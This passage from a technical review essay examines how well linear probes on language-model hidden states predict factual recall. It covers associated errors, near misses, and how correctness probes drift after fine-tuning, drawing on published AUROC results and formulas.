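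Another solution is to hold the external model's result fixed. Researchers could take only the questions Llama answered correctly and compare how well the two probes separate Gemma's successes from its failures, then do the same for the questions Llama got wrong. Llama's result would be the same for every question in each group, so it could no longer be the exact opposite of Gemma's. Hewitt and colleagues' method would also help because it measures how much the forecast improves when a probe on Llama's hidden states also receives Gemma's. Both tests could use the hidden states and labels that Ashuach and colleagues already have.

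Even a real private signal might not indicate correctness. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) compared whether an answer was right with whether the model, when asked afterwards, judged it right. The two usually agree, so Lu tested probes on cases where they conflict. Lu fitted a direction to the difference between right and wrong answers on either mathematics problems or questions about film actors, then tested it on the other subject. In all four models, whichever subject was used for fitting, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that the model rejected.

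Lu's finding may not apply to predictions made from the question, because Lu used hidden states from the end of the written answer and kept only questions that the model answered inconsistently, sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If it does apply, a self-probe could detect something about the target model that no external probe can, but it could still misclassify a confident error as successful recall.

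## Wrong answers that look like successful recall

A model can give a wrong answer because it strongly associates that answer with the entity in the question. For example, when asked for Barack Obama's birthplace, it might answer Chicago because its training text often mentions the two together. A rule based on popularity would predict a correct answer because Obama is famous. A probe could make the same mistake if the hidden state only indicates that the model has retrieved something closely linked to Obama.

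The example comes from Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* that hidden states reveal whether a model is recalling something, but not whether its answer is true. The version published in July 2026, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, has a subtitle with the more cautious claim that internal states "mainly" reflect recall, which fits the results better.

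### Sorting the wrong answers

Cheang and colleagues gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts about people in Wikidata. Each prompt asks for a father, mother, spouse or date of birth in a fixed form, such as "The name of the father of Joe Biden is". To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention to the tokens of the person's name and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions with and without the block, P and Q:

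JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = (P + Q) / 2

Here KL(P ‖ M) is the average of log₂(P / M), weighted by P. The divergence is 0 if the block changes nothing and 1 if the two distributions have no token in common. If only two answers were possible and the block lowered the probability of one from 0.8 to 0.1, the divergence would be about 0.40.

The threshold is the average divergence for correct answers. Wrong answers above it are associated errors, where the model relied on the subject about as much as it does when it is right, and wrong answers below it are unassociated errors. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. Mistral's counts were similar.

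The test shows that an answer depended on the subject's name, but not that the model had learned a specific false association. Even a guess can depend heavily on the name. For example, if the subject has a Japanese name, the model is more likely to give a Japanese first name for the father. Because the threshold is an average, some correct answers also fall below it, and the same rule would classify them as unassociated.

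### How the three classes compare inside the model

LLaMA-3-8B's correct answers depended on the flow of information that Geva and colleagues described, from the subject to the last position. Interfering with this flow also strongly changed the output for associated errors, but had less effect on unassociated ones. This difference follows partly from how Cheang and colleagues define the two kinds of error, which is by how much the output depends on the subject, so the hidden states are better evidence.

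At the subject's tokens, the vectors for associated errors were about 99% as long as those for correct answers. For unassociated errors they were about 96% as long at the first layer, and the gap widened towards the middle layers. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to how well the vector x inside a feed-forward network matches the network's output weights:

r(x) = ‖xᵀVVᵀ‖² / ‖x‖²

The columns of V are the directions that those weights amplify most, so r is the share of x's squared length that lies along them. r was lower for unassociated errors than for associated ones, which suggests that the model had learned little about these people in training. The lengths already differ at the first layer, so part of the difference may come from the tokens of the name, which an input-based predictor can also use.

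In the middle layers, attention carried about as much subject information to the last position for associated errors as for correct answers, and less for unassociated errors. When little subject information reaches the last position, prompts with the same template end in similar states. By layer 25, the average cosine similarity between last-position states (1 means the same direction) was about 0.5 among unassociated errors, but only about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors.

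Cheang and colleagues also computed a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when two groups form separate clusters. It was 0.40 for correct answers against unassociated errors and 0.002 for correct answers against associated errors. Even when the score is near zero, a linear probe might still find a usable difference. The score depends on distances across all dimensions, so variation between people can hide a small, consistent difference along one direction.

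### Which errors the predictors catch

Cheang and colleagues trained each predictor on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, then tested it on 200 of each. The table shows AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B, averaged over five random samples.

| Predictor | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
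| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views and the answer's probability do not help detect associated errors. All three probes also do much worse on these errors than on unassociated ones, but they still beat chance. The last-token probe's 95% interval is 0.66 to 0.72, so the 2025 abstract's description of the states as "indistinguishable" is too strong. With a cut-off of 0.5, this probe classified about 64% of cases correctly with associated errors and 90% with unassociated ones. On Mistral, its AUROCs were 0.63 and 0.92, respectively.

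The 0.69 could underestimate what the activations contain. The last-token probe used only the final layer, whereas Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues often got their best results from middle layers. A set of 1,000 associated errors may also be too small if their states vary as much as the similarity figures suggest.

However, Cheang and colleagues didn't train a text predictor on the same questions, so the 0.69 may partly reflect information in the question. For example, associated errors could be more common for birth dates than for mothers, and a probe at the last token can detect which of the two the prompt asks for. A probe at the subject can too, because all four templates put the relation before the name.

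A probe can get a high score on ordinary data without detecting any associated errors. Suppose a detector gives all correct answers and associated errors the same high score, and all unassociated errors a lower one. Counting ties as half, its AUROC on LLaMA-3-8B's answers would be

(7,381 + 1,406 / 2) / (7,381 + 1,406) = 0.92

This is higher than the 0.90 that Tamoyan and colleagues report for their probe on Gemma 2. A single AUROC for all errors can therefore hide a complete failure on one kind of error, so Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds separately.

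Asking the model several times doesn't solve the problem either. Cheang and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt and used the consistency of the answers as the predictor. Its AUROC was 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones, so models tend to repeat associated errors.

The researchers also trained LLaMA-3-8B to refuse prompts on which it had made unassociated errors, while keeping its correct answers to others. The retrained model refused 82% of new prompts that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, which is close to the 29.5% it refused among prompts that the original model had answered correctly. When they trained the model on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new prompts that had led to such errors.

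### Error rates for famous and obscure people

Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. In the most popular group, 52% of LLaMA-3-8B's answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. In the least popular group, 5% were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors.

For 100 questions about the most popular people, the rule "popular means correct" predicts success every time and is wrong 48 times. If a perfect detector of recall-like states marked all the correct answers and associated errors as recall, it would predict success on 52 + 14 = 66 questions and failure on the other 34. All its predictions of failure would be right, but 14 of its 66 predictions of success, about 21%, would be wrong because those answers are associated errors. The detector would avoid 34 of the popularity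 rule's 48 mistakes.

For the least popular people, a rule that always predicts failure is wrong five times in 100, and the perfect detector is wrong once. Activations could therefore improve popularity-based predictions mostly in the popular group, where page views can't separate correct answers from the many unassociated errors.

Cheang and colleagues emphasise that associated errors occur mainly on popular subjects. These errors rise from 1% of all answers in the least popular group to 14% in the most popular, but the share of correct answers rises about as steeply. Roughly one in six recall-like states leads to a wrong answer in the least popular group, compared with 21% in the most popular and 29% (1,406 of 4,912) over the whole dataset. If the popularity figures cover the same questions as the overall figure, the rate must be highest in the middle group. People who ask about famous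 subjects will see more associated errors, but there is no sign that a recall-like state is less reliable for those subjects than for others.

All these rates come from four relations and two models released in 2024, and would differ for other facts. But *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found a similar weakness when it grouped questions by how often the entities in the question and the answer occur together. As this frequency rose, models became more confident and gave the same answer more consistently, even when it was wrong. Every detection method tested got worse, and most did barely better than chance in the highest-frequency group. A count of how often a subject occurs with the correct answer also leaves out competing answers. For example, Obama may occur often with Honolulu but even more often with Chicago.

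### Evidence from the question and from the answer

Probes that run after the model has answered can use evidence from the answer as well as the question. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, separated these two sources in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including Qwen3-32B. They trained linear probes on hidden states from the answer to predict whether it was correct, using questions from PopQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions.

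They then blocked attention to the most important tokens of the question in every layer up to the one the probe used. In "What is the capital of South Carolina?", these tokens are "capital" and "South Carolina". They called a case question-anchored if the block reversed the probe's prediction, and answer-anchored if the prediction stayed the same. Blocking randomly chosen question tokens had much less effect.

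Two further experiments supported the division. When Luo and colleagues replaced the subject of a correctly answered question with another subject, the probe's prediction changed much more often in question-anchored cases. When they ran the model on its answer alone, the predictions shifted substantially in question-anchored cases but hardly at all in answer-anchored ones. So for some answers the probe relies on evidence in the answer itself, which may include wording typical of the model's guesses.

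The models were more accurate in question-anchored cases, which tended to involve popular entities, than in answer-anchored cases, which more often involved rare ones. Luo and colleagues conclude that the question-anchored signal dominates when the model has the relevant knowledge, and the answer-anchored signal when it doesn't.

The classification method could exaggerate this pattern. If blocking the question makes a probe predict an error regardless of the answer, only predictions of success can be reversed. Question-anchored cases would then be those where the probe originally predicted success, which would naturally have higher accuracy and more popular entities. Breaking down the results by the probe's original prediction would show whether this happened.

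A second probe could use ordinary hidden states to distinguish the two kinds of case, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.93 on the three models in the main comparison. Luo and colleagues used it to combine two specialised probes, which raised the AUROC for Llama-3-8B from 0.887 to 0.921 on PopQA and from 0.702 to 0.746 on Natural Questions.

According to Luo and colleagues, a forecast made before the model answers lacks the main source of evidence for rare facts. This may not reduce accuracy much, because always predicting failure is usually right for these facts. But it would make it harder to find the few that the model does recall.

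For well-known facts, the dominant signal comes from the question, which is available before the model answers. But Luo and colleagues measured this signal at the answer's tokens, where the model can combine information from the question with what it has just written. They don't show that the same signal exists at the end of the prompt. Associated errors also make up a larger share of answers about popular entities than about less popular ones, and both these errors and correct answers typically involve a strong flow of information from the subject.

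### Near misses

For short answers, the state at the end of the prompt already contains much of the coming answer. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, asked four models 2,256 factual questions with 62 possible answers, all of them countries, cities, languages or sports. For each answer a and each layer, Rana computed a centroid, the average last-position state of the training questions to which the model gave that answer:

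c(a) = average of h(q) over all questions q that the model answered with a

A question answered with "Chile" counts towards Chile's centroid whether or not the answer is correct. Rana then checked whether the state for a new question was closest to the centroid of the answer the model went on to give. In Llama-3.1-8B, this was true for 32% of questions at layer 14 and 71% at layer 15, and later peaked at 94%. The other models showed a similar jump at a single layer, which Rana calls the onset. The onset came between 47% and 71% of the way through the network. A control that used only the spelling of the question reached 11 to 18%.

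To test whether the models use these positions, Rana shifted the state of wrongly answered questions from the centroid of the given answer to that of the right one:

h_new = h + c(right) − c(given)

Near the top of the network, this made the models answer correctly in 83 to 97% of cases, compared with 2 to 4% for random shifts of the same size. Before the onset, it did so in at most 1% of cases.

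When two models gave different answers to the same question, each model's state at the onset was closer to the centroid of its own answer than to that of the other model's answer in 66 to 88% of cases. This model-specific information, the kind Ashuach and colleagues tried to detect with self-probes, concerns which answer the model will give, not whether that answer is right. The states for a wrong "Chile" and a right "Chile" are in the same region, which fits Cheang and colleagues' finding for associated errors.

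A model that answers a question wrongly can still pick the right answer when the same question is multiple choice. Rana calls an error a near miss if the model does this in at least three of four orderings of the options. Near misses made up 60% of wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B, 54% in Qwen2.5-7B and 52% in Gemma-2-9B, but only 6% in Llama-3.2-1B. Random picks would pass this test about 5% of the time, so the smallest model's near misses may mostly be luck. Many of the larger models' errors seem to involve facts that the model has stored but fails to recall, although a model can also find the right option by ruling out the others.

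For near misses, the right answer's centroid had a median rank of 1 to 2 among the candidates at the onset, compared with 4 to 8 for other errors. This rank separated near misses from other errors with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82. Ranking the candidates by the model's output probabilities worked about as well (0.77 to 0.82), but the model's confidence in its reply worked less well (0.49 to 0.66).

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) similarly distinguishes errors that persist however the user prompts the model from errors on questions that the model can answer in an equivalent form. However, near misses and associated errors are different categories. Rana didn't measure how much the answers depended on the subject, and an associated error could also be a falsehood that the model repeats in multiple choice.

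Like fact frequency, the two rankings that identify near misses can't forecast recall, because computing them requires the right answer. The gap between the two nearest centroids can be computed without it, and a small gap might indicate that two answers are competing. Rana used this gap only with features that do need the right answer, so how useful it is on its own is unknown. It also requires a fixed list of possible answers, and would miss any error in which the wrong answer's centroid is nearest by a wide margin. For confident errors based on false knowledge, *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) concludes that the most direct check is to compare the answer with outside evidence.

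## When the model is retrained and the question stays the same

Developers often train a model further after someone has built a predictor for it. The update teaches the model some facts and makes it forget others, but the questions about those facts keep the same wording, and the entities in them keep the same page-view counts. A predictor that uses only these inputs therefore gives the same score before and after the update. If a probe's score rises for facts the model has learned and falls for facts it has forgotten, the question text can't explain the change.

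Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 questions before and after an update, and the update corrects its answers to 200 of them but makes it wrong on 100 it used to get right. A fixed predictor that uses only the question text, with a fixed cut-off, makes the same forecast both times, so it is wrong once about each of those 300 questions. Its error rate over the 2,000 forecasts is therefore at least 15%. A probe on the model's hidden states has no such minimum, because its forecasts can change when the model does.

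Someone who knows what the new training data contain can update an input-based predictor. They can add the new documents to a fact count, but this never lowers the count, so the count can't reflect forgetting. A text classifier can learn the changes from new recall labels, but getting those labels requires asking the updated model the questions and grading its answers.

A probe might not need any of this. If its weights w stay fixed, the change in its score (before any sigmoid) is

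Δs = w · (h_new − h_old)

where h_old and h_new are the hidden states for the same question before and after the update. Δs is zero if the state moves only at right angles to w. It is also zero if the update changes only layers above the one the probe reads, even if the model's answer changes.

The full test would check whether Δs is higher for questions the model has newly learned to answer than for those it used to answer correctly but now fails. A fixed text predictor would get an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because its Δs is zero for every question. Apparently nobody has published this comparison for a recall probe, but several experiments come close.

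### KEEN before and after fine-tuning

Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned LLaMA2 7B separately for each of 20 entities from KEEN's test set, using paragraphs from the entity's Wikipedia page. They then applied the KEEN probe they had trained on the original model. On average, accuracy on questions about the target entity rose by 0.16 and its KEEN score rose by 0.18.

Page views would have predicted no change. But the two averages don't show that the score rose most for the entities whose accuracy rose most. A rule that raised the forecast for every entity the model had just been trained on would match the averages equally well. Training on paragraphs about a person also makes the name more familiar to the model, which could raise the score even if the paragraphs didn't answer the test questions.

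KEEN did worse on entities that the fine-tuning didn't cover. Gottesman and Geva scored 256 of them after each fine-tuning. Accuracy on these entities fell, as often happens when a model trains on narrow material, but their KEEN scores stayed roughly constant. (The paper's introduction describes these scores as tending to fall, which doesn't match its results section.)

For the model fine-tuned on one person's page, they picked out 85 other entities on which accuracy had dropped but the KEEN score hadn't. Average accuracy on these entities had fallen from 0.50 to 0.24, while the average score had gone from 0.46 to 0.49. The probe can therefore miss the loss of half of a model's correct answers. Because they selected the entities this way, the figures don't measure how common such failures are.

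### Did the facts survive in the middle layers?

Gottesman and Geva suspected that the fine-tuned model still encoded the facts but that its later layers no longer turned them into answers. They tested this with activation patching, which copies hidden states from one point in a computation to another.

In one test, researchers gave the fine-tuned model a question, took the states at the entity's tokens from a layer between 20 and 23, and inserted them at layer 30 of the same model, so that the entity's representation skipped most of the upper layers. Accuracy rose by 0.24, almost back to its original level. In another test, they took the states at all tokens from the same middle layers and inserted them at layer 30 of the original model, which raised accuracy by 0.27.

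The scoring was generous because a question counted as correct if patching from any of the four layers produced the right answer, which gave the patched model four attempts. For some entities, the patched model beat the original. On questions about "Recovery", the original model was right 17% of the time and the fine-tuned model was never right, but the two patching tests reached 50% and 67%. Patching therefore does more than restore lost answers. Giving the original model four attempts as well would show how much of the gain comes from the scoring.

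Still, the size of the recovery suggests that much of the information survived. KEEN reads layers 23 to 25 and can't detect damage in later layers. It may have correctly measured what the model had stored but failed to predict what the model would answer. Calderon and colleagues describe this gap between storage and recall.

The fine-tuning made 100 passes over text about one person, so it may have changed how the model responds to questions in general rather than damaged its memory. A probe on a higher layer at the end of the question would be more likely to detect either problem, but Gottesman and Geva didn't try one.

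### The model's own yes-or-no judgement

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, studied what updates do to a different signal. They ask the model "Can you answer this question correctly?" and compute

J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

from its output probabilities. J is not a probe on hidden states. An update can change both the states and the way the model converts them into "yes" or "no", whereas a fixed probe always converts a given state into the same score.

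Fu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on facts, then measured how well J separated the questions each model answered correctly from those it got wrong. They also trained the updated models on the yes-or-no question itself.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after fact training | AUROC of J before | AUROC after fact training | AUROC after judgement training as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
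| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% | 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% | 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 74% | 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

Every model became more accurate, but J became less reliable in six of the seven. The evidence for a general decline is weaker than that count suggests, because the two smallest models were already near chance and only Qwen2.5-3B's AUROC fell by more than 0.05. Qwen2.5-7B more often output "no" for questions it could answer, while Qwen2.5-32B more often output "yes" for questions it got wrong, so no single adjustment to the cut-off would fix both.

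A separate experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 TriviaQA questions. Its accuracy rose from 68.0% to 87.4% on those questions but fell from 67.2% to 54.6% on 1,000 other TriviaQA questions. J's AUROC fell from 0.702 to 0.458 on the trained questions and from 0.688 to 0.519 on the others. Three more runs, with different random seeds and a larger batch size, had an average AUROC of 0.627 on the other questions. The AUROC consistently fell, but how far it fell depends heavily on how the training is done.

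### Retraining the judgement as the model learns

Fu and colleagues first tried to repair J by teaching the model facts more gently. They sampled the model's own replies, replaced only the wrong answers, and trained only on the answer words. Accuracy on the other questions was now 67.9%, slightly above the original model's, but J's AUROC was still only 0.603.

They then recorded which questions the model answered correctly at several points saved during this training, and trained a single adapter (a small set of extra weights) to predict those results for all the saved versions through the yes-or-no prompt. A question that the model learned to answer halfway through is labeled "no" for early versions and "yes" for later ones. No function of the question text alone can fit both labels, so the adapter has to use something that differs between the versions. Training the adapter this way raised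 the AUROC to 0.770, and a final stage of reinforcement learning raised it to 0.809.

The intermediate versions may not be necessary, since judgement training on the final model alone also worked for all seven models in the table. The AUROC of 0.809 isn't evidence of self-knowledge, because Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' text classifiers did at least as well on TriviaQA, though with different questions and labels.

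Fu and colleagues also taught the model three batches of facts in succession and compared an adapter frozen after the first batch with one retrained each time. These are the results on questions outside the batches:

| After batch | Model accuracy | AUROC, frozen | AUROC, retrained | "Yes" to questions it got wrong, frozen | "Yes" to questions it got wrong, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.9% | 0.798 | 0.798 | 45.5% | 45.5% |
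| 2 | 64.4% | 0.776 | 0.800 | 68.8% | 20.2% |
| 3 | 66.1% | 0.754 | 0.797 | 75.2% | 19.5% |

The frozen adapter's ranking got only slightly worse, but its cut-off failed. By the third batch, it predicted success on three quarters of the questions the model got wrong, even though the model's accuracy had barely changed. A system that used these predictions to decide when to search would have missed most of the model's errors.

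Direct edits to the weights give weaker evidence. Fu and colleagues used MEMIT, an editing method, to insert 200 facts. Accuracy on those facts rose from 3.5% to 64%, and the AUROC of J fell from 0.594 to 0.553. But only seven of the 200 answers were correct before the edit, which is far too few for a fall of 0.041 to mean much.

Probes share the general risk that a predictor fitted to one version of a model can mislead on the next. But we can't infer the size of a probe's drop from this one, because hidden states might still separate known from unknown facts after the model has stopped expressing the difference as "yes" or "no". J is also sensitive to things that hardly affect recall. Putting unrelated words before the question lowered its average from 0.60 to 0.18, while accuracy rose slightly. Fu and colleagues didn't include a hidden-state probe in their comparison, so their results don't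 show whether one would have been more reliable.

Invented facts make the test particularly clean, because they have no page views and the model can't have known them before training. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, taught models fictional facts and then trained them, on TriviaQA only, to judge yes or no whether they knew a fact. They report that the models' judgements about the fictional facts also improved. They take this to rule out familiarity alone as the explanation, but training on a made-up person also makes that person's name familiar.

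### Fixed probes on later versions

Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a fixed correctness probe in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*. Their probe is a small transformer that reads the target model's hidden states at many layers and predicts how often the model will answer a question correctly. They trained it on an early version of OLMo3-7B and applied it to later ones. Averaged over six benchmarks, its AUROC was 0.764 on the version from training step 200,000 and 0.751 on the last version. On Apertus-8B, a probe trained on an early version scored 0.743 on the final version, compared with 0.786 for a probe trained on the final version itself.

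Liu and colleagues infer that the relation between hidden states and correctness hardly depends on the model's particular weights. Stable question difficulty could also explain the result, because questions that are hard for an early version tend to stay hard for later ones. Liu and colleagues don't report a text classifier, and five of their six benchmarks test mathematics, reasoning or code. On MMLU, the benchmark closest to factual recall, a probe trained and tested on the same version reached only 0.674.

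In another experiment, Liu and colleagues damaged the model and kept the questions the same. They added random noise to the weights of OLMo3-7B and applied the probe they had trained on the undamaged version:

| Model | Actual average score | Average predicted by the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.498 | 0.516 | 0.789 |
| Some noise | 0.459 | 0.504 | 0.776 |
| More noise | 0.292 | 0.456 | 0.760 |

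With more noise, the model's average score fell by 0.205, but the probe predicted a fall of only 0.060, less than a third of the actual drop. The AUROC barely changed because the probe still separated hard questions from easy ones. A high AUROC on each version of the model is therefore poor evidence that a fixed probe has tracked the change in score between versions.

Probes for other properties range from very stable to useless after an update. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models and applied them to later versions of each. The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the AUROC on one test set changed by −0.011 to +0.027. So a probe can keep working after the states change substantially. But whether a request is harmful depends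 on the prompt and doesn't change when the model is updated, so a probe that always repeated its old score would pass this test. A recall probe that did the same would be wrong about every fact the model had learned or forgotten.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked probes for information given in the prompt as a model was trained on coding with reinforcement learning. A fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714. With the probe refitted at each stage, the score fell only to 0.792, so about half of the loss came from not refitting. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps.

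### Refitting after an update

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* also describes a repair that needs no labels. It runs the old and new versions of a model on the same texts and fits a map from the new states to the old ones:

h_old ≈ A · h_new + c

The old probe can then be applied to the mapped states. In all nine cases tested, this restored the probe's performance. For recall, however, a map that turned every question's new state into exactly its old one would make the probe repeat its old forecasts, even for facts that the model has since learned or forgotten. Fitting the map on texts unrelated to the update would reduce this risk, but checking the result still requires new recall labels.

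The safer course is to ask the updated model a fresh sample of questions, grade its answers, and refit the probe and its cut-off. This need not take much work, since a simple probe can be fitted with few labelled questions. The sample should include facts from the new training data and facts outside it, because KEEN's score followed the gains on the entities it was tested on but did not reflect many of the losses elsewhere. The same labels can be used to refit a text classifier with almost no extra work, as a baseline for the new probe.
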